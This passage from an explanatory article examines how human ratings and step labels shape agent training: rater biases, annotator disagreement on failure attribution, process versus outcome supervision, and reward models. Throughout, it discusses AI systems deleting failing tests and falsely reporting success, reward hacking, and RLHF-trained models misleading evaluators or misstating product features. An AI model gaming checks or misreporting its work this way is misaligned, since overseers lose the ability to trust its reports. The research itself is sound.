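| Run B: keeps the test, muddled report | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The average step is equally good in both runs, but the run with the deleted test gets the higher rating. To work out the value of each action, the reward model also needs some other runs. Suppose it has a run of five ordinary steps, which the developer rates 2, and a run of four ordinary steps and a clear report, which gets a 5. It now has four equations and four unknown rewards:

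- 5 × ordinary = 2, so an ordinary step is worth 0.4
- 4 × 0.4 + clear report = 5, so a clear report is worth 3.4
- 4 × 0.4 + muddled report = −3, so a muddled report is worth −4.6
- 3 × 0.4 + deletion + 3.4 = −0.5, so deleting a test is worth −5.1

All the runs have the same length, so only each action's value relative to an ordinary step matters. The model scores the reports exactly right, with a clear one 3 better than an ordinary step and a muddled one 5 worse. But it scores deleting a test as only 5.5 worse, when the developer considers it 8 worse. It understates the harm by almost a third because the deletion happened in the middle of the run. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model would predict that run A beats run B 92% of the time, whereas a developer who added up the steps would prefer run A only 50% of the time.

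Deleting a second test makes this worse. If run A had two deletions, the most extreme step would still be −6 and the last step would still be 5, so the rating would stay at −0.5. A reward model trained on equal numbers of runs with one and two deletions can't fit both. If the other rewards stay fixed, least squares gives a penalty of 3.3 per deletion, compared with the developer's 8.

Adding a slightly bad step to the end of an episode can also raise its rating, as in the cold-water result. A rater who follows the peak-end rule would give −6 to a run of four ordinary steps that ends with a deletion. If the agent then takes one more step, worth −1, the rating rises to −3.5. A plain sum of step rewards can match this only if the extra bad step gets +2.5, so the agent would learn to follow a serious mistake with a minor one. Real raters probably mix the peak-end rule with averaging, which would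 make all of these errors smaller.

A more flexible reward model could fit the ratings better. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes models that carry hidden information from one step to the next, and gives the peak-end rule as one possible use. Such a model could learn that a second deletion doesn't lower the rating, but it would then reproduce the developer's bias instead of correcting it. Correcting it requires a separate assumption about which part of the rating is a mistake. That can't be identified from the ratings alone, because the developer might really believe that one deleted test ruins a run and a second makes it no worse.

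### Changing what the rater sees and when they answer

Bewley and Lecue tried to reduce the peak-end effect by showing people two short videos side by side, on an endless loop and with no time limit, so that viewers could recheck any part. They expected this to reduce the effect only partially, and they did not test whether it did. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo describe a standard video testing method that also allows replay, in which participants may watch a sample repeatedly before settling on a score.

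Replay should help with steps that a reviewer missed or forgot. It may do little about a step that the reviewer remembers but gives too little weight, which is how Kahneman and colleagues explained the neglect of duration in the cold-water study. Showing relevant totals, such as the number of tests deleted, might work better, because people give duration more weight when they notice it.

Viewing two runs side by side prevents one kind of order effect, since neither run comes first, but the order of steps within each run can still affect the judgment. Comparing runs doesn't remove the peak-end effect either, because the students in the cold-water study were comparing two trials when they chose the more painful one. Few people could follow two long coding sessions at once.

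Hiding the outcome is the most direct protection against outcome bias. It is probably safer than telling people to disregard the outcome, because even those who thought it shouldn't count were swayed by it. For the database clean-up, a reviewer would see the command and the missing backup, but not whether the records survived. The drawback is that outcomes are sometimes informative, and a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a fix is right without seeing the tests run. One solution is to collect and keep two ratings, one before revealing the result and one after. The first rating would depend on how well the reviewer can foresee the consequences.

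Rating an episode as it happens doesn't correct the final rating. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without the discomfort dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, about the same proportion as before. The benefit comes from having a program combine the moment-by-moment ratings. Reviewers should also rate each step separately, because updating one running score after every step would encourage the bias towards late information.

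Continuous ratings also lag behind the events being rated. In *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001), listeners took about 10 seconds to react to a sudden drop in sound quality and about 30 seconds to react to an improvement. An agent can take several actions in that time, so matching each rating to the action on screen would often credit or blame the wrong one. Pausing after each step would avoid this but make the review much slower.

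*PREFAB* (2026), a method for labelling people's emotions, saves effort by using the peak-end rule to choose which moments people label. Applied to agent trajectories, this method would direct attention to dramatic steps and endings, so a test that the agent quietly deleted in the middle could go unlabelled.

Even accurate ratings of every step may not add up to a good judgment of the whole. In the study by Siro and colleagues, ratings of single responses explained 58% of the variation in overall impressions, while answers to questions about the whole conversation, such as whether the user finally accepted a suggestion, explained 83%. Part of that gap arises because workers rated only three responses per conversation and answered the broader questions on the same page as the overall rating. But some qualities belong to a run as a whole. For example, five sensible edits can still leave a program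 with two incompatible designs, a problem that labels on the individual edits would not show.

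## How reliably can people judge single steps?

Two careful reviewers who read the log of the same failed run often blame different steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,140 failed agent runs to test whether language models can find the step that caused a failure. People had to produce the answer key, and they found the task hard too.

The runs averaged 156 steps and included fixing software, planning trips and using websites. In each run, several roles, such as a planner, a hotel specialist and a verifier, shared the work. Twenty-two computer science students read the task, the full log and the result of the automatic check, so they knew the run had failed. They then named the responsible role and the root-cause step.

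The annotators had a written rule for finding the earliest decisive error that nobody had repaired by the end of the trajectory. Steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error don't count. If a planner gives a wrong instruction and another agent follows it, the instruction is the root cause. If a verifier later misses the error, the root cause is still the step that introduced it.

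At least two students labelled each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of answers. The students named the same role in 66.1% of the pairs.

| | All pairs | Pairs that blamed the same role | Pairs that blamed different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
| Median gap in steps | 5 | 0 | 42 |

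When two students chose different steps, their choices were within five steps of each other only 17% of the time, so most of these pairs probably disagreed about what had gone wrong, not just where it began. If every run had exactly one right step and students rarely chose the same wrong one, 40.3% agreement would mean that each student found the right step about 63% of the time (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40).

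Practice may help, since pairs had chosen exactly the same step only 24.7% of the time on 100 earlier calibration runs, though those were different runs. Two experts settled the remaining disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs it reviewed, some because blame was still ambiguous.

Labels this noisy are still good enough for some purposes, such as comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues scored six automatic methods against the students' answers, picking one student's answer at random for each run, and repeated this 10,000 times. The same method matched the most answers every time. Errors in individual labels largely average out in such a comparison, but not when someone wants to know what went wrong in one particular run.

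### A mistake about the price of a room

In one of these runs, a user asked for a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At step 72, a search returned prices for places to stay. The hotel agent recorded five of these places in steps 73 to 77, each time treating the price of one night as the price of two. The agents eventually chose the place from step 74, which the hotel agent had noted as "$317 for 2 nights".

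The verifier approved the budget and later rechecked the accommodation without noticing the error in the lodging total. Near the end, the manager corrected an arithmetic mistake in the money for food and activities, from $357 to $257, but did not correct the lodging total. Two nights at $317 cost $634, which, with $596 for flights, brought the trip to $1,230 before meals.

The answer key attributes the error to the hotel agent at step 73, where the misreading began. But the property recorded at step 73 wasn't the one that broke the budget, which came a step later. The search results also didn't specify whether the prices were per night, so a reviewer might put some of the blame on step 72. A reviewer who thinks the verifier's whole job is to catch such mistakes might choose a much later step, although the rule doesn't allow that. A reviewer could even look for a different error, because the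 automatic check failed the plan for breaking common-sense requirements and never tested the budget.

### Agreement on whole runs

People agree more often about whether a run succeeded. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer, and had two annotators independently judge whether each of a sample of runs had completed its task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.88 for the three agents in the sample. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

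kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because one of the agents completed only about 5% of its tasks. Two annotators who each passed 5% of its runs at random would agree about 90% of the time. The real annotators agreed on 98.6% of this agent's runs, which gives a kappa of 0.86.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of agreement about phone agents. Two to four graduate students judged each of 931 runs, and pairs agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time. About half of the runs had succeeded, so kappa is roughly 0.77.

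Hu and colleagues' annotators also marked the root-cause step of each failed run, but the published agreement figures cover only whether the task was complete. Two other papers measure agreement on finer labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators experienced in debugging multi-agent systems looked for the responsible agent and the step where the failure began. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled each of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The table uses kappa for two of the studies and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also corrects for chance, for another.

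| Study | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether the whole task was complete | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Responsible agent | Alpha 0.72 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Step where the failure began | Alpha 0.64 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Key labels describing how each run failed | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Root-cause step | 40.3% exact matches |

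The high figures for coding agents are harder to interpret because both annotators started from the same draft. A language model first labelled each run and gave supporting evidence, and the annotators then checked and corrected its labels, so they agreed wherever neither made a change. The students who labelled the 156-step runs also had help from a language model, but it only summarised what the agents had done and gave no opinion about blame.

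These studies used different tasks, agents and annotators, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.88 doesn't measure the difference between judging steps and judging runs. The questions also differ in difficulty. Judging whether a run succeeded means choosing between two answers, while finding the root-cause step in a 156-step run means choosing among 156. Guessing would rarely find the exact step in a run that long, so 40.3% is far better than chance.

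### Narrower questions about steps

Step labels can be very reliable if the question is narrow enough. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which an agent has to complete in order. An annotator answered four questions about every step of a run, and an experienced reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's answers.

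| Question about the step | Kappa between annotator and reviewer |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it for? | 0.987 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 |
| Did it make progress on the subgoal? | 0.869 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 |

Agreement on the first two questions was higher than any of the figures for whole runs, and agreement on the other two was within the range of those figures. The annotators had a list of subgoals, so they didn't have to decide what the agent should have been doing. They also didn't have to weigh an error at step 40 against one at step 70. They had experience with this kind of labelling and had passed tests on sample tasks, and the team had removed tasks with unclear goals or with subgoals that didn't depend on each other.

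Some ambiguity remained. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. People could reasonably disagree about whether that step is progress. Feasibility is also hard to judge when an option may be in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened.

Checklists are another way to narrow the question. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking a restaurant table and posting the details to a group chat. Each task had a checklist of about eight criteria. Four people graded 128 runs between them, on each criterion and on overall success, and the researchers compared their grades with those of a language model that had seen the whole run.

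The model's grades matched human grades on 89% of whole tasks (kappa 0.77) and 86% of single criteria (kappa 0.69). They always matched on whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but differed on 15% of the criteria about whether it had reported something correctly. This suggests which criteria leave room for interpretation, though it doesn't measure how well people agree with each other.

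Graders sometimes found it harder to agree on overall success than on single criteria. The grader who agreed least with the model about whole tasks (0.64) agreed with it most about single criteria (0.72). Jang and colleagues attribute this to borderline runs, in which the agent met most but not all of the criteria. Graders have to decide whether nearly finishing counts as success, and with a checklist they don't make that decision until the end.

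### Several steps can share the blame

Some disagreement would remain even if every reviewer were careful and had unlimited time, because a failure takes place over several steps. Zhao and colleagues mark three of them. The decisive error determines the eventual failure. The point of no return is the step after which the agent never recovers, although in principle it might have. The first visible sign is the earliest evidence in the log that something is wrong. In the coding agents' failed runs, their median positions were around steps 7, 12 and 16.

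In the run with the deleted test, the decisive error is step 3. The agent could have restored the test until it reported success at step 8, so step 8 is the point of no return. The first visible sign might appear at step 7, when the test results list one fewer test than before. A reviewer who marks step 7 has noticed the right problem, but a learner that penalises step 7 will discourage the agent from running tests.

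Different benchmarks ask annotators to find different steps. The students who labelled the 156-step runs looked for the earliest error that was never repaired. According to their paper's comparison of benchmarks, the annotators of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* looked for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which it could still have completed the task. Combining labels from these datasets would therefore create disagreements even if every annotator had followed the instructions.

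Repairs make the search harder because a reviewer has to check whether each error was still there at the end. In the coding run, step 4 looks worse than step 3, but the agent later undoes step 4. In the travel example, the manager fixed an arithmetic mistake but left the more serious one in place, and a reviewer who saw a correction to the budget might assume it was now right.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure only in combination. Suppose an agent connects a program to the live database to read a setting, and later runs a clean-up script that deletes every record. The script would have been harmless on the test database, but here it destroys the customers' data. Leaving out either step would have prevented the loss. A reviewer who follows the "earliest error" rule has to decide whether connecting to the live database was an error.

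Expected returns give a definite answer here, but the answer depends on how often the agent runs the script. Suppose nothing else can go wrong. If the agent runs the script in 90% of its runs, connecting to the live database lowers the chance of a good result from 100% to 10%, and running the script lowers it to zero. If the agent runs the script in only 10% of its runs, connecting lowers the chance by 10 points and running the script lowers it by the other 90. The actions and the damage are the same in both cases, but most of the blame shifts from the connection to the script.

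Other failures build up from many steps that each do little harm. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The agent treated the command as still running and waited 96 times, until it had used up all its allowed actions. A reviewer can mark the step where the agent first misread the screen, but every later wait was another chance to notice the mistake.

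People may also disagree because they have different ideas about how the agent should have approached the task. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label every step of 289 runs. The experts could mark any number of steps, and explained for each what was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. They differed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper gives the example of one analyst who expects the agent to search the web first, and so sees starting with code as a mistake, and another who finds it acceptable.

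In and colleagues conclude that several answers can be valid at once, so they keep them all and rank the steps by how many experts marked each one. Annotators following the older instructions in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) instead had to choose one agent and one step, even if no agent made an obvious mistake, and were told to "allow for some subjectivity". The resulting answer key is tidy, but it hides the disagreement from anyone who uses it to train or test a model.

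Some of the experts' disagreements may still have been errors, since a person can miss something in a long log and give a convincing reason for blaming another step. The written reasons help to distinguish these oversights from differences in what the experts expect from the agent. If one expert points out a fault and the others then accept it, they had overlooked it, but if they still disagree, they probably expect different things.

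### What a single step leaves out

Knowing the outcome gave the students a large advantage over someone who judges steps as they happen, although it can also make a reasonable decision look worse. Hu and colleagues found that errors of planning, perception or stopping at the wrong time went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and that 60% were noticed only at the last step. In one run, an agent auditing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and made up charges at step 14. The false charges then appeared in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. A reviewer who saw only step 14 would have needed the payment records to notice the error.

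Judging steps separately also hides interactions between them. In the database example, a reviewer who saw each step alone and assumed that the script would run on test data could label both steps good.

A reviewer can also lose sight of the overall purpose. If one of the coding agent's subgoals were "get all the tests to pass", deleting the failing test would complete it. Two annotators would easily agree on that, but their high kappa would not measure whether the developer wanted the test deleted.

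Jang and colleagues tested a language model that judged one step at a time. For each step, it received the task, a screenshot, the agent's action and the agent's stated reasoning, and listed the criteria that were now met. The same model also judged whole runs, and the table compares both versions of the judge with the human graders. Because the judge was a language model, its mistakes are only indirect evidence about people.

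| | Judge of whole runs | Judge of single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whole tasks (kappa) | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Agreement on criteria (kappa) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria it wrongly counted as met | 79 | 188 |

The step-by-step judge was more lenient than people. On average it counted 83% of the criteria as met, while people counted 70%. This is partly because the researchers counted a criterion as met if the judge marked it as met at any step, even if a later step undid it. An agent that booked a table for the right time and then changed the booking by mistake would still get credit.

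This rule also accumulates small errors. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met in 1% of screenshots, independently each time. Over 40 steps, the chance of at least one false mark is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Combining people's step labels in the same way would cause the same problem, even if those people were careful. Checking each criterion again at the end of the run would remove many of these errors, but that means judging the whole run.

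### Feedback to an agent that is still learning

Reviewers of old logs can take their time, and the agent in the log doesn't change. A person who trains an agent as it acts has to judge quickly, and the agent changes during training. In the database example, the blame for each step depended on how often the agent ran the script, so a trainer would have to change the labels as the agent's habits changed to keep them correct.

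People seem to adjust their feedback to the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog and found that they gave the same behaviour better feedback when it was an improvement than when the dog had previously done well.

This makes sense if a label means "better than what you usually do", which is close to the definition of an advantage. A developer might praise a coding agent for reproducing a fault when it rarely does so, and stop once it always does. But a learner that treats praise as a fixed reward would then lower its estimate of how valuable reproducing faults is. Pooling early and late labels doesn't help, because the average would depend mostly on when the developer gave them. The learner needs a record of which version of the agent each label was for.

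Live feedback also arrives late, as the continuous ratings of sound quality did. TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2008 method for training agents with live human feedback, uses typical reaction times to spread each signal over the steps the person was probably reacting to. If an agent acts five times a second and a trainer takes 0.6 seconds to react, the trainer is responding to what the agent did about three steps earlier.

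Correcting for reaction time doesn't help with an error that nobody could have recognised at the time. If a mistake happens at step 7 but the first evidence of it appears at step 16, a trainer may react to that evidence within a second, and the correction will still attribute the mistake to the wrong step.

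## What do models learn from outcome verdicts and from step labels?

Researchers first compared outcome and process supervision for language models on school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and people can check the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong, and had people check solutions with the right final answer for wrong steps.

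The most outcome-based method generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained the model on those that reached the right answer. The other methods in the table trained it on complete solutions written by people, which are demonstrations, not step labels. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. One reward model had learned from final answers. The other started from that model and also learned from nearly 10,000 human step labels.

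| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on human-written solutions barely improved the final answers, although a full solution takes hundreds of tokens and a final answer takes one to four. It seems to have improved the reasoning steps more, but the last column is imprecise. In the first row, for example, both reviewers found a wrong step in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one reviewer did in 31.7%.

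### Right answers from wrong steps

One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on final answers correctly answered 12, but in its reasoning it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day".

A program that checks only the answer gives this solution the same label as a sound one, so training makes both the nonsense and the correct arithmetic more likely. At the rates in the first row, about 15% of the model's solutions (76.5% × 19.8%) had a right answer and a wrong step, and outcome supervision would reward all of them.

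Even so, the outcome-trained reward model learned a good deal about which steps were correct. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. When they trained a policy against this reward model instead of against the final answers, the share of correct answers with a wrong step in their reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

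They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In the coding run, by contrast, deleting the test doesn't stop the agent from fixing the bug.

### Labels up to the first mistake

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. People marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative step.

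When labeling stops at the first mistake, step labels are easy to compare with outcome verdicts. The two differ only for wrong solutions, where the step labels also show where the first mistake is.

The researchers used the step labels to train a reward model, then tested how well it could pick a correct solution from many. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were right. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

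These two reward models had learned from different solutions, however. The outcome-trained one had about ten times as many. The step-trained one had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had found convincing, because labelling those taught it more. (In a later test, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.) Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the same solutions throughout and had the large step-trained reward model provide labels in place of people. Only the labels varied:

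| Label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Each step, up to the first mistake | Anything after the first mistake |
| Whether every step was right | Where the mistake is |
| Whether the final answer was right | Where the mistake is, and whether a right answer came from sound reasoning |

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and final answers gave the worst. The gap between the top two rows shows how much is lost by not knowing where a mistake is, and the gap between the bottom two shows how much is lost by rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues consider the middle row the fairer example of outcome supervision, because competition problems produce unusually many answers that are right by luck.

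They also explain, from their own data, why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. A small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as the dataset grew. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that step labels produce a better judge, but not what happens when a policy trains against that judge.

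### Step labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels, so researchers looked for ways to generate step labels automatically. A common method samples fresh completions from each step, as VinePPO does, and uses their success rate as the step's label. Other methods don't need separate completions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and the policy's own attempts.

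Labels made from completions measure the chance of success after a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. On an easy problem, a model may recover from a wrong step in seven completions out of eight, so the step gets a high score. A correct step on a hard problem may get a low score because only one completion in eight succeeds.

The labels are also noisy. Suppose a bad step cuts the chance of success from 60% to 40%, and the program runs eight completions from just before the step and eight from just after it. In 28% of cases, the measured success rate won't fall at all, so the step will look harmless. Running more completions reduces this noise but takes more computing time, and the labels still won't reflect anything the final check ignores.

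### Reasoning models trained on answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained without step labels. The model made 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The training method, GRPO, gave every token in an attempt the same credit. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

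Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for either. This fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that enough varied whole-run scores can replace step rewards, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a language model. The training also required a capable starting model. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, they didn't improve meaningfully on the competition problems.

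DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a step-level reward model:

- General reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step.
- Judging whether a step is right is hard. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The policy learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this costs computing time and complicates the work.

The company did find such reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. But it considered the benefit too small to justify the extra computation during large-scale training.

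*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that step rewards might have prevented R1-Zero from learning to correct itself. This is plausible under some labelling schemes. Uesato and colleagues, for example, marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. In the coding run, deleting the test, undoing the wrong edit and making the right fix would all be marked incorrect, so a model couldn't learn from those labels how to recover.

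R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, because its training checked only the answers and neither flaw affected whether they were right. DeepSeek rewarded the next version for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek had to use reward models trained on preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

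### Steps that only look right

A step-level reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. A policy trained against it can therefore discover steps that score well without being right. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained this way learned to produce nonsensical text or unnecessary steps.

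Adding up step rewards can explain the unnecessary steps. Suppose each step's reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, and every step gets 0.9. Five steps total 4.5 and 20 steps total 18, so the policy gets more reward for adding steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that uses the logarithm of the probability instead. Five steps then total −0.53 and 20 total −2.1, so the policy gets more reward for writing fewer steps and may leave out some that a reader needs. The 2024 paper reduced the problem by clipping the step rewards and keeping their total within bounds.

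Neither change helps if the reward model mistakes a plausible step for a valid one. The textbook warns that a policy may then learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Human labels don't remove this risk, because careful reviewers often disagree about which step was wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit the mistakes they share.

Step rewards can also fail to teach a model anything. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports attempts to divide reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks and explicit tags. The researchers tried rewards based on a language model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. A reward that seemed sensible for linear algebra also looked very different from one for logic, so each new kind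 of task would have needed its own reward design.

### Agents that use tools

The mathematics results may not carry over to agents, because an agent can often recover from a mistake that would invalidate a proof. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) wrote *ToolComp*, a set of 485 tasks that require several tools in sequence, such as a web search followed by a Python calculation. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and had each choose the best of 30 attempts at every task.

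The step-trained reward model chose an attempt with the right answer 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the outcome-trained one. When the attempts came from a model already trained on good runs, the step-trained reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 percentage points higher than the outcome-trained one.

This lead depended on how the researchers combined the step scores into a score for the whole run. The table shows the results for the better set of attempts.

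| Score for the whole run | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of step scores | 23.06% |

The step-trained reward model would have come far behind the outcome-trained one if its step scores had been multiplied together, the method that worked best for Lightman and colleagues. Nath and colleagues explain that the product favours short runs, and that the lowest and average scores penalise an agent for a wrong step even if it recovers. The winning method used the highest score, which usually came from a late step, when it was already fairly clear whether the agent had succeeded, so it partly measured the outcome. Using the highest score would also be a poor way to catch a deleted test, because one excellent step can hide any number of bad ones.

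The comparison also favoured step labels because the researchers tried several versions of the step-trained reward model on the benchmark and reported the best. GPT-4o made the training labels, and its judgments were imperfect. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 71% and 73% at telling a flawed step from a person's correction of it, where guessing scores 50%. Newer models would probably do better.

More detailed labels, which covered the agent's thought, its choice of tool and the tool's input separately, lowered the share of correct choices from 60.25% to 49.48%. Leaving out the tool's output lowered it to 55.43%, which suggests that a reward model judges a step better when it is given the step's result.

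*ToolComp* tested how well reward models choose but didn't train an agent against them. Researchers who train agents often combine outcome rewards with step rewards. *LeTS* (2025) does this for models that search for information, because an outcome reward ignores redundant searches in a successful run and useful ones in a failed run. It adds rule-based rewards that check for redundant knowledge within a run and compare knowledge across several attempts at the same question. In August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still listed conflicting signals and difficult calibration as weaknesses of combining the two.

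Agents that operate phones and computers raise a further problem, because later actions can undo earlier ones. An agent trained on the single-step judgments in Jang and colleagues' iPhone experiments could be rewarded for booking a table even if it later undid the booking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, consider it an open question whether a model trained on step labels for mathematics can find errors in medicine, law or biology, where reasoning is less orderly and errors are more ambiguous.

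### Judging a result that looks good

Final answers in mathematics are easy to check, but people who rate an agent often see only its report or a summary of what it did. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work by Lang and colleagues (2024), which suggested that feedback from people who can't fully observe an assistant's actions could teach it to deceive them.

This can happen even if the people are suspicious and judge as well as anyone could from what they see. Suppose a coding agent fixes the bug in 60% of its runs. A fix is worth 10 to the developer. An honest report of failure is worth 2, because the developer then knows the bug is still there. If the agent deletes the failing test and reports success without fixing anything, the result is worth 0.

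The developer sees only the report and a list of passing tests. If the agent hides every failure, a report of success is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so a well-informed developer scores it 6. An honest report of failure scores 2, so the agent gains 4 points by hiding a failure, while the developer loses 2. A list of deleted tests would help, but more scores of the same kind won't.

People can also misjudge work they can see in full. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks and had people assess answers from before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, which people had three minutes to judge. In the other, the model wrote a program, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test.

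For the question task, the researchers trained one version against a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments and another against one built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human errors | Wrong answers that people accepted |
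|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the reviewers' tests but failed on other inputs.

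Reviewers with more time would probably have caught more of these mistakes. But Wen and colleagues chose the time limits to match common practice, and a developer who reviews hundreds of agent actions may spend even less time on each. The experiment also shows why a reward model's accuracy before training poorly predicts what a policy will learn from it. People could often spot the original model's mistakes, but training favoured mistakes that they missed.

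### Waiting for the consequences

One remedy is to ask for the verdict after the person knows the outcome. Liang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A language model played the customer and gave the feedback.

The researchers measured how much the customer really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 would score 0.8.

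In one example, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three has it. A customer who gets an accurate answer buys nothing and has a benefit of 0. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback described two of the televisions as having 8K resolution. A customer who believes this may be pleased with the advice, buy one of them and have a benefit of −1.

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero. With delayed feedback, the customer made a choice, then learned from a simulation whether the product met the requirement, and only then gave feedback. Satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the benefit ended above zero. A separate study with people also found that delayed feedback improved both measures. The chatbot trained with delayed feedback also did better on a standard test of truthfulness than the one trained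 with immediate feedback, although both had trained only on shopping.

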